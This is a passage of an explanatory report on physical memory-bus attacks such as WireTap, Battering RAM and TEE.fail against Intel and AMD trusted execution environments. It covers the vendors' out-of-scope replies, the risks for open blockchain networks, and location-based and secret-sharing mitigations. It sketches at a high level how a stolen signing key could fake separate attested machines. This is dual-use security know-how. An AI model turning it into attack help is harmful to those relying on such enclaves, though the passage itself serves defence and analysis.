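Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and that it would not list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. It pointed to a setting on some newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised users to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left this position unchanged. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise said that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues report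 that, according to Intel, no software update can change the encryption in its existing processors.

This position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and other customers, because the cloud company has guards, locked rooms and a reputation to protect. It is much less reassuring for a blockchain network that anyone can join with a machine at home, because the network accepts a valid attestation instead of knowing who owns the machine.

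Since the attacks, several such networks have been adding checks that a machine is in a known data centre, or accepting only processors they know to be in secure places. These measures make an attack harder, but users must then trust the cloud company and its staff, as well as whoever verifies the location. KU Leuven mentions that an attacker could still reach a machine through maintenance workers or government surveillance.

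Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret among several data centres, which would force an attacker to break into more than one. This works only if the machines really are separate. Someone with a stolen signing key could present several ordinary computers as secure machines belonging to different providers, pass every attestation check, and collect enough shares to read the secret. The defence is again to know who owns each machine.
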